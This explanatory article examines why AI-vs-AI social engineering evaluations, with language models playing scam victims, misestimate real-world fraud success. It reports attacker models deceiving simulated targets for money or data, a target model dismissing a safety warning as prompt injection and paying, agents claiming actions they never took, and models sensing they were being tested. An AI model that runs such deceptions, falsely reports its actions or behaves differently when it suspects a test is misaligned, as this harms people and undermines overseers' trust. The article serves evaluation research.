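# What simulated social engineering conversations leave out, and how that biases their results

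## What is a simulated target, and what does it not have?

Social engineering is the practice of deceiving or manipulating a person into giving up money, information or access. It usually relies on a pretext, a false story that gives the person a reason to comply, such as that the caller works for the bank or that a recruiter has a job to fill. NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions in its glossary entry *social engineering*. Some cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while another also includes unauthorised access and fraud. The broader definition fits the research better because many of the attacks that researchers simulate end in a payment.

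Language models can now keep up such a deception over a whole conversation, and developers and academics want to know how well they do it. Testing them on real people is slow and raises obvious problems, so evaluators often have the system under test, the attacker model, converse with a second language model, the simulated target. The simulated target plays the person whom the attacker tries to deceive, following a persona prompt that tells it who it is and how to behave. Evaluators run many conversations and report the simulated success rate, which is the share of conversations in which the target does what the attacker wants. Most readers of that number want to know the field rate, which is the share of real people, approached in their ordinary lives, who do what the attacker wants.

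AI companies publish results from tests with simulated targets. OpenAI has reported results from MakeMePay, in which one model tries to persuade another to give it money. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports success rates of 24% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 405-billion one, in a test where the 70-billion model also played the target and judged the outcome.

A simulated target is a model that stands in for a person, so its behaviour is of interest only as evidence about people. A model can also be the actual victim, as in *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), which attacked AI agents that handle payments and messages for users.

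### One conversation, step by step

*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes SE-VSim, a system used to generate 1,350 conversations modelled on LinkedIn messaging. The attacker had a malicious goal in 900 of them, and the other 450 were harmless approaches for comparison.

In a malicious conversation, the attacker poses as a recruiter, a funding agency or a journalist and seeks personal identifiers, financial details, or patents and trademarks. The attacker model's instructions specify the role and the information, call for persistence and stealth, and require it to stay inside LinkedIn messages even if the target asks to move elsewhere. The target's instructions are much shorter. They give a randomly generated name and describe one personality trait, at its high or low end, from the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness,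 extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), a standard scheme in psychology. They include nothing about the target's job, finances, acquaintances or day. The scenario prompts leave the attacker's side to make up the target's employer, industry and background.

The attacker writes first. At every turn, each model receives only its own instructions and the conversation so far, then writes its character's next message. The conversation ends after ten turns, and the target cannot block the sender or leave a message unanswered.

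Two human annotators then graded each malicious transcript on a three-level scale. The top grade means the target tends to release sensitive information, which can include anything not publicly available. The middle grade means the target gives nothing sensitive away but seems to believe the attacker, for instance by agreeing to a later call. The lowest grade means the target resisted. GPT-4o-mini served as a third annotator, and agreement among the three was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.796, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The grades are therefore a fairly reliable reading of the transcripts, but this agreement doesn't show that the simulated targets behave like people.

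Kumarage and colleagues found that highly agreeable and highly conscientious simulated targets gave in more often, and they cite studies of real people that found the same. This agreement is weaker support for the simulation than it seems. The persona prompt for high agreeableness describes someone always willing to help, so a model that follows the prompt will write a helpful character whether or not agreeable people really fall for fake recruiters. The studies they cite on conscientiousness conflict, since their review of earlier work lists low conscientiousness as the risk factor, so either result would have matched some earlier finding.

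Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, ran a larger experiment with different stopping rules. They paired eight models with one another in both roles, in English and Chinese, and collected 18,648 dialogues across ten types of fraud drawn from case descriptions by China's Ministry of Public Security. The attacker, ScamBot, is given a detailed character sheet, while the target, VictimBot, is given a few sentences. In the published example, VictimBot plays an ordinary online shopper with a recent order, chatting with someone who claims to be from customer service, and must use placeholders instead of real account details or amounts. The conversation ends when the target falls for the scam or recognises it, or after ten turns. The attacker model then reports the outcome, and two annotators check the report against the transcript and correct any errors.

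ScamBot succeeded in 4.1% of the Chinese dialogues, VictimBot identified the scam in 37.9%, and 29.6% ended without a resolution. In English, the figures were 5.4%, 32.6% and 41.3%. The remaining dialogues broke down, mostly because of a model's safety rules. Excluding them would raise the success rates to about 6% in Chinese and 7% in English. Yuan and colleagues had already left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused at the first turn.

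The paper warns against treating its success rates as estimates of how well scams work in the world. The rates depend heavily on which model plays the target. In English, attacks succeeded in 0.8% of dialogues with DeepSeek-R1 as the target and 16.5% with Qwen-Max, although both were prompted to play the same kind of ordinary consumer. An attack can also count as successful when the target only promises to act. In a published investment scam dialogue labeled a success, the target writes that it will set up an account and make a small test deposit, but there was no account or deposit.

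### Why evaluators use simulated targets anyway

The most obvious reasons to use simulated targets are cost and speed. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, ran 1,200 conversations about a marketplace delivery-fee scam for at most 18 dollars. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a phishing study of real employees, took twelve months and more than 13,000 emails, and split its participants into 30 groups partly to keep colleagues from warning one another. A developer assessing a model before release probably can't wait that long. Some experiments would also be nearly impossible with volunteers. For example, Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025), in *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, evolved phishing strategies over many generations and needed a score for every message in each generation.

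Simulation also holds the target fixed, so differences between attacker models are easier to see. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of security tests from Meta, list standardisation, speed and low cost as advantages. They also concede that simulated victims may not behave like real people and that the results are more approximate than those of a well-designed human study.

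Observing a field rate also raises an ethical problem, because the researcher has to deceive people who have not agreed to the particular deception. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) sets out conditions under which security researchers may do so, first among them that no less deceptive method would work. It treats deceiving machines as less directly problematic than deceiving people. Full disclosure removes the problem but also prevents much of the measurement. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew that the spear-phishing messages (phishing tailored to one recipient) were simulated and AI-generated, and they rated how convincing they found them. A person can find a message convincing in a survey and never click on it at work, or find it unconvincing and click anyway.

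### The five absences

Kumarage and colleagues admit that SE-VSim does not model impulsivity, digital literacy or "situational stressors", and they explain that such things are hard to build into a simulation because they depend on context. Yuan and colleagues name emotional responses, contextual knowledge, actions outside the platform, and contact that lasts a month. Sorted by what the real person has and the simulated target lacks, the missing context comes to five things:

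- Competing tasks and time pressure. A real target reads the message in the middle of something else. A simulated target has no other work, and no deadline passes while it composes a reply, however urgent the attacker claims the matter to be.
- Emotional state. The persona prompt can describe a frightened or lonely person, but the model that reads the description has no racing pulse and no empty evening ahead.
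- Prior relationships. The sender is a stranger with no history, even when the pretext has him posing as an old acquaintance.
- Verification channels, meaning ways to check a claim outside the conversation, such as a call to a known number or a question to a colleague.
- Consequences over time. The target has no money to lose and no next day on which to regret losing it, and a deception that would take weeks in life has to fit into about ten turns.

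Some designs supply part of what a simulated target usually lacks. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), the model that plays an employee of the energy company Enron has access to a role, recent emails and past correspondence with the sender, and it may ignore the message. But its prompt also includes a warning that the sender might be compromised and an instruction to take particular care to avoid phishing, which few real recipients get along with the email.

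### From one rate to the other

These absences act at different points between the arrival of a message and the loss. The field rate is a product of four probabilities:

Field rate = P(target attends) × P(complies, given attention) × P(no outside check stops it) × P(carries the act through)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the product is exact. "Attends" means the person notices and takes in the message. "Complies" means they decide to do what it asks. An outside check may be the target's own phone call or a bank employee's question. The last factor covers everything that can still go wrong for the attacker after the decision, such as when the person puts it off, gets stuck on a payment form, or changes their mind overnight.

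A simulated conversation usually measures only the second factor. The first is fixed at one because the model has to answer every message. The third is close to one because the target has nobody to ask. Independent verification appears as a strategy in roughly half of the VictimBot dialogues, but the target can only write that it would like to check. Sometimes insisting on this is enough to stall the scam, so the second factor includes a little of the third. The fourth is one whenever the simulation treats saying something as doing it. Sato and colleagues stop even earlier, asking their target only to rate its likelihood of clicking from 1 to 10. What a model says is also a poor guide to what it does. He and colleagues gave agents real tools in a simulated environment and checked the logs. Over the Chinese tasks, they counted between 54 and 287 claims per model of actions that the agent had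 never taken.

Simulations measure the second factor, whether an attentive person complies, under artificial conditions. Hurry, fear and trust in a familiar sender all affect compliance, and the simulated target has none of them. Instead, a single model predicts how the character would respond, and in the VictimBot data these predictions varied twentyfold depending on the model.

For comparison with human targets, *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) reported on a survey of people who had told the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, that scammers had approached them. According to *These Behaviors Make You a Scam Target*, from the US financial regulator FINRA, nearly half of the more than 1,400 respondents never engaged with the scammer, 30% engaged and lost nothing, and 23% lost money. A little over two in five of those who engaged therefore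 lost money. Rates were higher on social media, where 91% engaged and 53% lost money, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Who Gets Scammed, Who Doesn't?* (2019). The survey's *Exposed to Scams* tip sheet adds that 51% of those who reported that a third party, such as a cashier or bank teller, had intervened avoided a loss. None of these is a field rate. People who delete a message without a thought rarely report it, so the true share who engage is probably lower. "Engaged" also mixes attention with the first steps of compliance.

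A simulation overrates an attack when it reports a success rate above the field rate, and underrates it when it reports one below. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people take in a message, 40% of those decide to comply, outside checks let 70% of them through, and 80% of the rest complete the payment. By the formula, the field rate is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 6.7%. A simulation that perfectly measured only the decision to comply would report 40%, about six times the field rate.

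Leaving out the other three factors can only push the simulated rate above the field rate, since none of them can exceed one. A simulation therefore underrates an attack only if it underestimates the second factor by enough to outweigh the three it omits. In the example, the omitted factors multiply to 0.168, so the simulated target would have to comply less than about 17% as often as an attentive real person. But if nearly everyone reads a request, it comes from someone they already trust, and nobody thinks to check it, the three factors multiply to nearly one. A simulated target that is only slightly too suspicious is then enough to underrate the attack.

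## How much of the error comes from missing context, and how much from the model playing the target?

A simulated target can comply too often or too rarely because the persona prompt leaves out context, such as a meeting that starts in five minutes or a colleague at the next desk. It can also do so because of simulator bias, the error that comes from how language models behave when they play people. Adding those details to the prompt might correct the error from missing context, but simulator bias would remain.

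To measure simulator bias alone, researchers have to give people and models the same brief and the same conversation partner, as they have done for customer service.

### People and models playing the same customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) compares human and simulated customers on τ-bench, a benchmark for airline and retail customer-service agents. Each task describes a customer, what they want and any constraints. Normally a language model plays the customer and talks to the AI agent under test, which can look up and change records. The benchmark then checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. For this study, 451 paid online participants played the customers, producing three conversations for each of 165 tasks. The researchers also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent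 was GPT-5.2 throughout.

They compared the two groups on four behavioural measures, each built from simple counts over the customer's messages:

- Communication style covers the length of messages, how many have three words or fewer, and how many contain a polite phrase.
- Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals and how early, for example the number of order numbers and email addresses per message.
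- Clarification covers hedging, expressions of certainty, questions, and pushback such as asking whether the agent is sure.
- Error reaction covers frustration, changes of approach and accusatory language. The accusatory words include "scam".

The score for each count is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the model's value and H is the human value, so it is 100 when the two are equal. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The study's overall score, the User-Sim Index, averages the four measures with two others. One is how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator tracks its success rate with people on easier and harder tasks. The other is how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

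The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with another. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, models with higher general ability were not reliably better at playing customers.

Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29.0% of people's. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did (14.6% of messages vs. 7.3%) and changed its approach more than twice as often (19.1% vs. 8.4%). UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, averaged 4.8 identifying details, such as order numbers, per message, while people averaged 2.6. Simulators also used less accusatory language than people.

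These differences made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with the four models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions rather than to realism. The absolute figures deserve some caution because the automatic check is crude, and participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes. The comparison between human and simulated customers should be more reliable, since the same check scored both groups.

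Since people and models worked from the same instructions, and neither had a real flight to change, missing context can explain only a little of the gap. It may explain some because paid participants, unlike models, have a reason to type as little as possible. The measured gap could also be too small, because the researchers kept only the human conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-play, which may have removed some of the least cooperative people.

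### Why an over-cooperative target helps an attacker

An attacker needs much the same things from a target as a service agent needs from a customer. If an attacker wants personal details, a target that volunteers them early has already given up some of them. A target that always replies in full, polite sentences gives the attacker something to use in every message, whereas a real person might reply with one word. A model playing the target can also express doubt in one message and go along with the request in the next, so hedging does not necessarily protect the target.

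The reaction to errors matters most for deception, because false stories tend to contain mistakes. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human customer bluntly rejected it and repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologised for being unsure which booking was right and approved three extra bags on a booking that the agent had just said did not match the trip. A target who reacts this way would help an attacker get past a mistake in the pretext.

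Simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent was were higher than people's by over half the length of the scale. It also reported more willingness to use the agent again, although it judged task success slightly more strictly. The same bias might affect evaluations that ask a simulated target for a rating instead of an action, as Sato and colleagues did.

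The study did not measure deception. Its participants played customers seeking help from an agent that was trying to help them, so cooperation was usually in the customer's interest. The 14-point difference in success rates therefore suggests only that a simulated target will be too easy to deceive as long as nothing in the conversation makes the model suspect fraud. It does not estimate how much simulation inflates a scam's success rate.

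Zhou and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling the model to be less helpful on 50 tasks. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But hedging rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion fell from 1.3% to 0.7% despite the instruction to show frustration. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist, but correcting one habit can disturb others.

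### What simulators miss and invent

Coding and writing conversations show a similar pattern. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users of AI assistants. A language model extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 real conversations, and the simulator was given that goal and held its own conversation with an assistant. Another model described what each user asked for, how they responded, what background they gave and how they wrote. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how real and simulated users were spread across them.

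The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On coding, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. On writing, the corresponding figures were 0.020 and 0.411, and the closest simulator was UserLM-8b, whose training data overlapped with the test conversations.

Mehri and colleagues then reported which user behaviours Gemini 3.1 Pro missed or invented in coding conversations. The model rarely reproduced terse, transactional or authoritative users, and it invented users who were too enthusiastic and grateful, with frequent greetings and farewells. It did reproduce users who reject a proposed solution or point out errors, so its simulated users were not always cooperative. But rejecting code that doesn't work is different from refusing a polite stranger, so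 this result may not carry over to social engineering targets.

This comparison doesn't separate the two errors. The real users had their own code and reasons for fixing it, while the simulator had a summary of the goal. The simulated users may have been less terse partly because they lacked that context. They also talked to a different assistant. Zhou and colleagues provide stronger evidence of simulator bias because their participants had the same brief as the models.

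Mehri and colleagues also found that many simulators behave alike. In 30% of pairwise comparisons between simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, much smaller than the gap between any simulator and real users. An evaluator who gets the same result with several simulated targets may therefore only be seeing a bias they share. Mixing simulators that behaved differently helped a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding gap from 0.246 to 0.226.

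A simulator that does well in one setting can do badly in another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people, came within 0.001 of Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. In the customer-service study, it scored 46.9, the lowest index of all 31 simulators, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. So good results on coding or customer service don't show that a model can play the victim of a scam.

Part of the cause may be the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that a small Qwen model was closer to real users before this training than after it. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) also lists five challenges for simulating people, taken from a position paper by Anthis and colleagues. One of them is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the person it is talking to.

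If training causes the bias, different training might reduce it. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained a model called DITTO with written criticism as well as scores. The model attempts a task, a judge model explains what was wrong, and the model tries again with the criticism in view. Training then uses both attempts. DITTO's average score across ten tests of human simulation was 36% higher than the original model's. None of the tests was a scam, and language models graded some of them, so a higher score doesn't always mean closer agreement with people. Sun and colleagues also report that ordinary reinforcement learning made the model worse at keeping secrets, and that their method preserved this ability better. An evaluator who used such a model as a target would have to check how well it keeps secrets, because an attack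 often counts as successful when the target gives one away.

### Targets that are too suspicious

The opposite bias appears when the model detects a scam that the character might miss. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, describe a "superuser" effect, in which models show more knowledge than average people and give answers that are too perfect. They argue for this effect rather than test it experimentally, but it applies naturally to fraud, because a model told to play an ordinary shopper has still been trained on a great deal of text about fake customer-service calls.

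Yuan and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect might be. As the target in English dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the scam 61.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 20.3%. In Chinese, the figures were 69.3% and 15.5%. The attackers, the persona and the missing context were the same for every target, so the difference must come mostly from the models, and at most one of the two can be close to the human rate. Without human participants, nobody can tell which, if either. Llama fell for the scam in only 8.0% of English dialogues, and 58.8% ended with nothing resolved, so its low detection rate did not mean that it was easily fooled.

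The persona prompt may have added to the suspicion. It uses the phrase "claims to be" and bans real details, and a shopper contacting a real help desk gets neither hint.

A model's safety rules can also be mistaken for human resistance. In English, 32.3% of dialogues broke down when ERNIE 4.0 played the target, and 12.9% when Llama did. Since the attackers were the same, the target's rules probably account for some of the difference. An evaluator who counts every breakdown as a failed attack is partly measuring those rules. Providers can also interfere. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025), which describes an educational scam simulator, reports that the word "scam" led OpenAI to flag conversations and restrict the developers' access.

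Those developers wanted a target that could be fooled, so they instructed it to be kind and understanding. They also chose a Gemini model because OpenAI's models were more assertive. This suits a teaching tool, but a success rate measured against such a target would largely reflect the developers' choices.

Squire shows how much the persona prompt can affect the results. In the delivery-fee scam, three of the four buyer personas paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller model went along with the scam. The fourth, a guarded buyer, paid in 21%. Each prompt lists what will persuade that buyer, and the guarded buyer's list includes a phone number. In the 16 conversations where the model Kimi invented one, the buyer always paid. These results measure whether an attacker model finds and meets the stated condition, not how often a cautious person would accept an unverified number.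 Squire also had the same model play both sides, so a wary model would be scammed less often as the buyer, which would make it look safer as the seller.

In 35 conversations, buyers played by Meta's Muse mistook safety warnings for prompt injections, text meant to override a model's instructions. In one, the seller model dropped its role and warned the buyer not to send money. The buyer model reasoned that its persona instructions took priority, ignored the warning, and later paid. A person might also ignore such a warning, but not because of persona instructions.

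There is less evidence on test-awareness, where a model suspects that the situation is staged. Squire found signs of it in 90 of the 934 conversations in which the seller's reasoning was readable. In nine of them, a payment address ending in example.com prompted the suspicion. The models that suspected a test were mostly the ones that refused to run the scam. But Squire coded test-awareness only for the seller, although the buyer's prompt mentioned "a simulation harness".

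A model playing the target may resist when a person would not if it treats the conversation as a test of spotting fraud, or pay more readily than a person would if it treats the money as fake. Squire suspects that mentioning a simulation made the buyers more cooperative.

Human participants can have a similar problem. The researchers in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of scam detection, told participants that a simulated call might be fraudulent, and acknowledged that this raised their suspicion from the start. Replacing the model with a person removes the simulator bias, but doesn't by itself recreate ordinary conditions, in which people aren't expecting a scam.

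### A design that would separate the two errors

To separate the errors, an experiment would try the same attack on people and on models, with and without the context. This gives four success rates:

| | Context absent | Context present |
|---|---|---|
| Person | P₀: a volunteer plays the target from a short brief | P₁: a real person meets the attack in ordinary life (the field rate) |
| Model | M₀: a model plays the target from the same brief (the usual simulated success rate) | M₁: a model plays the target with the context supplied |

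The total error of the usual simulation is M₀ − P₁, which splits into two parts:

M₀ − P₁ = (M₀ − M₁) + (M₁ − P₁)

The first part is the error that supplying the context removes. The second is simulator bias, the error that remains afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P₁ is 7%, P₀ is 30%, M₀ is 40% and M₁ is 35%. The total error is 33 percentage points. Adding context to the simulation removes only 5 of them, leaving a simulator bias of 28. A study that compared people and models without context, as Zhou and colleagues did for customer service, would find a gap of 10 points. The two estimates differ because context lowers people's compliance by 23 points and the model's by 5. A description of an interruption may affect a model much less than a real interruption affects a person, and only an experiment with all four cells can detect this.

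The two errors can also cancel. If M₀ were 7% instead of 40%, the simulation would match the field rate exactly, but only because the model played a target more suspicious than a person with the same brief, which lowered the rate by 23 points and offset the error from missing context. The match could disappear with a different attack or model.

None of the deception studies below measures all four cells, and there may be no study that does. *Engineered Persuasion* and *SCRIPTMIND* come closest to P₀, since their participants knew about the simulation or the possible fraud. The year-long phishing study of employees measures P₁ for email. The nearest conversational equivalent is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), in which an AI agent tried to build emotional trust over WhatsApp with volunteers who didn't know it was an AI. Yuan and colleagues, Kumarage and colleagues, and Squire all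 measure M₀, and the simulation of Enron employees partly meets the conditions for M₁. These studies use different attacks and count different things as success, so subtracting one result from another would mean little.

The easiest comparison to add is between P₀ and M₀. Volunteers could play the online shopper from Yuan and colleagues' brief, talk to the same attacker models and use the same placeholders. Like the model, they would have nothing to lose. The brief should not mention fraud, and some conversations should be with genuine customer service, to avoid the suspicion that affected *SCRIPTMIND*.

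## What happens when the target is busy or hurried?

Being busy makes people worse at telling deceptive messages from genuine ones, but it also makes them ignore more messages, which protects them. A simulated target has nothing else to do and has to answer, so it shows neither effect. Leaving out the target's workload can therefore make the simulated success rate too high or too low, depending on the attack.

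### Habit and careful reading

Research on phishing distinguishes quick from careful processing. Someone reading quickly relies on a few surface features, such as a familiar logo or a subject line that looks work-related. A careful reader considers whether the request makes sense and checks details such as the sender's address. Arun Vishwanath, a communication researcher at the University at Buffalo, treats habit as a separate influence, because people open and answer much of their email with little thought.

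Vishwanath (2015), in *Examining the Distinct Antecedents of E-Mail Habits*, used a simulated phishing attack to compare the influence of e-mail habits with that of how people processed the message. Habits were associated with stable personality traits such as conscientiousness and emotional stability, while processing depended on whether people had enough contextual information. Habits and processing together influenced the outcome.

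Habit can also undo training. *Suspicion, cognition, and automaticity model of phishing susceptibility* (Vishwanath, Harrison and Ng, 2016) cites evidence that trained people soon return to their email routines and the effect of the training fades. Someone can therefore know the warning signs and still click out of habit, but a model playing the target has no email routine to return to.

Field data show that some people click on phishing emails much more than others. In *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 staff and faculty. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in their next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. Hydari and colleagues estimate that the earlier click itself, along with the training page it triggered,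 accounts for between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of the 10.7-point gap. They conclude that most repeat clicking comes from lasting differences between employees, although at the top of their range the earlier click would explain about two-thirds of the gap. The lasting differences could be habits, weak technical skills or a job that is always hectic, and the logs don't separate these.

### Sensitivity and threshold

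Experiments on haste often use signal detection theory, which separates two reasons a person might miss a deception, low sensitivity and a high decision threshold. Suppose every message arouses some amount of suspicion. Deceptive messages arouse more on average than genuine ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the reader can't tell the groups apart. The decision threshold is the amount of suspicion at which the reader rejects a message.

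Researchers calculate d′ from the share of deceptive messages that a person catches (the hit rate) and the share of genuine ones that the person wrongly rejects (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If c is the threshold, measured from the average for genuine messages, the share of deceptions missed is Φ(c − d′), where Φ(x) is the proportion of the area under the normal curve that lies below x. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the averages for genuine and deceptive messages, at c = d′/2, so the miss rate and the false alarm rate are both Φ(−d′/2).

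Suppose that haste lowers d′ from 2.0 to 1.2 and the threshold stays neutral. The miss rate rises from Φ(−1.0), about 16%, to Φ(−0.6), about 27%. The miss rate also rises to 27% if d′ stays at 2.0 and the threshold moves from 1.0 to 1.4, but false alarms then fall from 16% to 8%. The reader has become worse at telling the messages apart in the first case, but only more willing to accept them as genuine in the second.

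If an evaluation contains only attacks, a target that refuses every request would appear to be excellent at detecting scams, whether it is a person or a model. Evaluators also need to include some harmless conversations and count how often the target refuses those.

### What experiments on haste have found

Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 university students and staff to judge 18 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones on a six-point scale. They told one randomly chosen group that it had five minutes for the whole task. The other group worked at its own pace and usually took 10 to 15 minutes. Average d′, a measure of how well people distinguish phishing emails from genuine ones, was 1.00 under time pressure and 1.19 without it.

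This effect is small. With a neutral threshold, it would raise the miss rate from about 28% to 31%. Neutrality is a reasonable assumption here because participants overall missed about 33% of the phishing emails and wrongly rejected about 31% of the genuine ones. The drop of 0.8 in the illustration above is roughly four times what Jones and colleagues measured. Their participants knew to look for phishing and could win a cash prize for accuracy, so haste might impair detection more in an ordinary inbox.

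In *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*, Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023) also found that sensitivity improved when time pressure was lower. They ran two email-sorting experiments with 191 participants each, and participants in the first did not know the study was about phishing.

Keeping something else in mind can have a similar effect. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, ran two online experiments in which people judged emails while remembering information for another task. Y94's *Multitasking Makes Workers More Vulnerable To Phishing Scams* (2025) reports that one group had to remember eight digits and the other two. People with a heavier memory load detected phishing less accurately. Reminding people to look out for phishing improved accuracy and reduced the harm from the memory load. The reminder helped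 more with emails that promised a gain than with those that threatened a loss.

University accounts of this study conflict on the threatening emails. *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025) reports that these emails made people more vigilant even without a reminder. A release from Binghamton University, where one of the study's authors works, quotes a researcher as saying that such messages are the hardest to detect no matter what people do. It is therefore unclear whether distracted people are more at risk from emails that threaten them or from emails that offer a prize.

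A persona prompt that warns of phishing, like the one in the Enron simulation, or hints at it, like the "claims to be" in Yuan and colleagues' brief, may affect the model as the reminder affected people. The simulated target is then reminded but not distracted, which is close to the best condition in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

The number of emails has a less consistent effect. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) reports three experiments in which participants sorted emails. A high email load made the task seem harder in the first experiment, and lowered accuracy in the third when half of the emails were phishing. Detection was close to chance throughout, so there was little room for load to make it worse. In the second experiment, people were less sensitive to phishing when it was rare, as it is in most inboxes. Simulated targets typically haven't read the long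 run of genuine messages that a real target has usually read before the deceptive one arrives.

### When people may ignore a message

Participants in these sorting and judging tasks had to judge the emails they were shown. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, instead gave 26 people an inbox and some work to do. The participants stood in for a sick colleague who was organising an event, and filled in a planning spreadsheet using information from her emails. Each participant spent 15 minutes on an inbox of 15 emails and 15 minutes on one of 30, which came with twice as much spreadsheet work. Both sessions included two phishing emails. The researchers asked participants to report anything suspicious but did not tell them that the study was about phishing, and nobody had to open every email.

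When the workload doubled, reading time fell from 21 seconds per email to 11, as the researchers had expected. The number of people who clicked on at least one phishing email also fell, from 12 to 8, although the researchers had expected more clicks. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.386).

The researchers then looked at whether the phishing emails seemed relevant to the task. Two of the four emails used generic terms such as "report" or "document" that could have related to the event. These attracted 11 clicks under the low workload and 8 under the high one. The other two, which were less relevant, attracted 5 clicks under the low workload and none under the high one. In interviews, 14 of the 26 participants said they had ignored at least three of the four phishing emails because they were not relevant.

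Zhuo and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and even the fall from five clicks to none narrowly misses the usual standard for significance on an exact test. They emphasise that the effect of relevance was significant under high workload but not under low workload. But the gap between relevant and less relevant emails was eight clicks in one case and six in the other, so the data are weak evidence that workload changed the effect of relevance. The interviews support a simpler explanation, that busy people dismissed emails that didn't look like part of their job.

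Evidence from workplaces seems to point the other way. *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 397 hospital employees about six weeks after a simulated phishing email and matched their answers with whether they had clicked. The employees could ignore the email, yet those who felt busier and more pressured at work were more likely to have clicked (standardised coefficient 0.16). Intending to follow the security rules made no significant difference. The full model explained only 4.4% of the variation in clicking, so workload was a weak predictor.

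The hospital study can't show that workload caused the clicks. The analysis included only 12.8% of the employees who received the survey, and the questions covered how busy people generally felt rather than what they were doing when the email arrived. Some might also have described themselves as overworked because they had been caught clicking. The number of daily emails had no significant effect. However, *Testing individual differences in phishing vulnerability within an integrated, information processing model*, an earlier study of people targeted by a real phishing attempt, found that high email volume made people more susceptible.

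The findings probably disagree partly because "busy" covers different conditions. Jones and colleagues found that hurrying through a set of emails lowers sensitivity. Having other work to finish can also keep a person from reading the deceptive email at all, as seems to have happened in Zhuo and colleagues' experiment. Mental load may even help when it comes from judging whether messages are legitimate. Zhuo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people under a high load of this kind were less susceptible to phishing. The hospital survey combines all of these effects, and its result may also depend on how well the phishing emails matched hospital routines.

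### How forced attention changes the result

Hurried people can miss more deceptions yet fall for fewer attacks, because they ignore more messages. As an illustration, suppose that 40% of busy recipients attend to a message and that everyone who attends and misses the deception complies. With the hurried miss rate of 27%, the attack succeeds against 0.4 × 0.27, or about 11%, of busy recipients, compared with 16% of unhurried recipients who all attend to the message. The two rates would be equal if about 58% of busy recipients attended.

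The comparison is a little unfair to people who aren't busy, because they skip messages too. If 70% of them attended to the message, the attack would also succeed against about 11% of them, and being busy would make no difference overall. A simulation that reported 16% would still overstate the attack's success rate against both groups.

Unread messages matter even more given the smaller effect that Jones and colleagues measured. Time pressure raised the implied miss rate only from 28% to 31%, so if hurried people read about 11% fewer of the deceptive messages than unhurried people do, the attacker gains nothing from time pressure.

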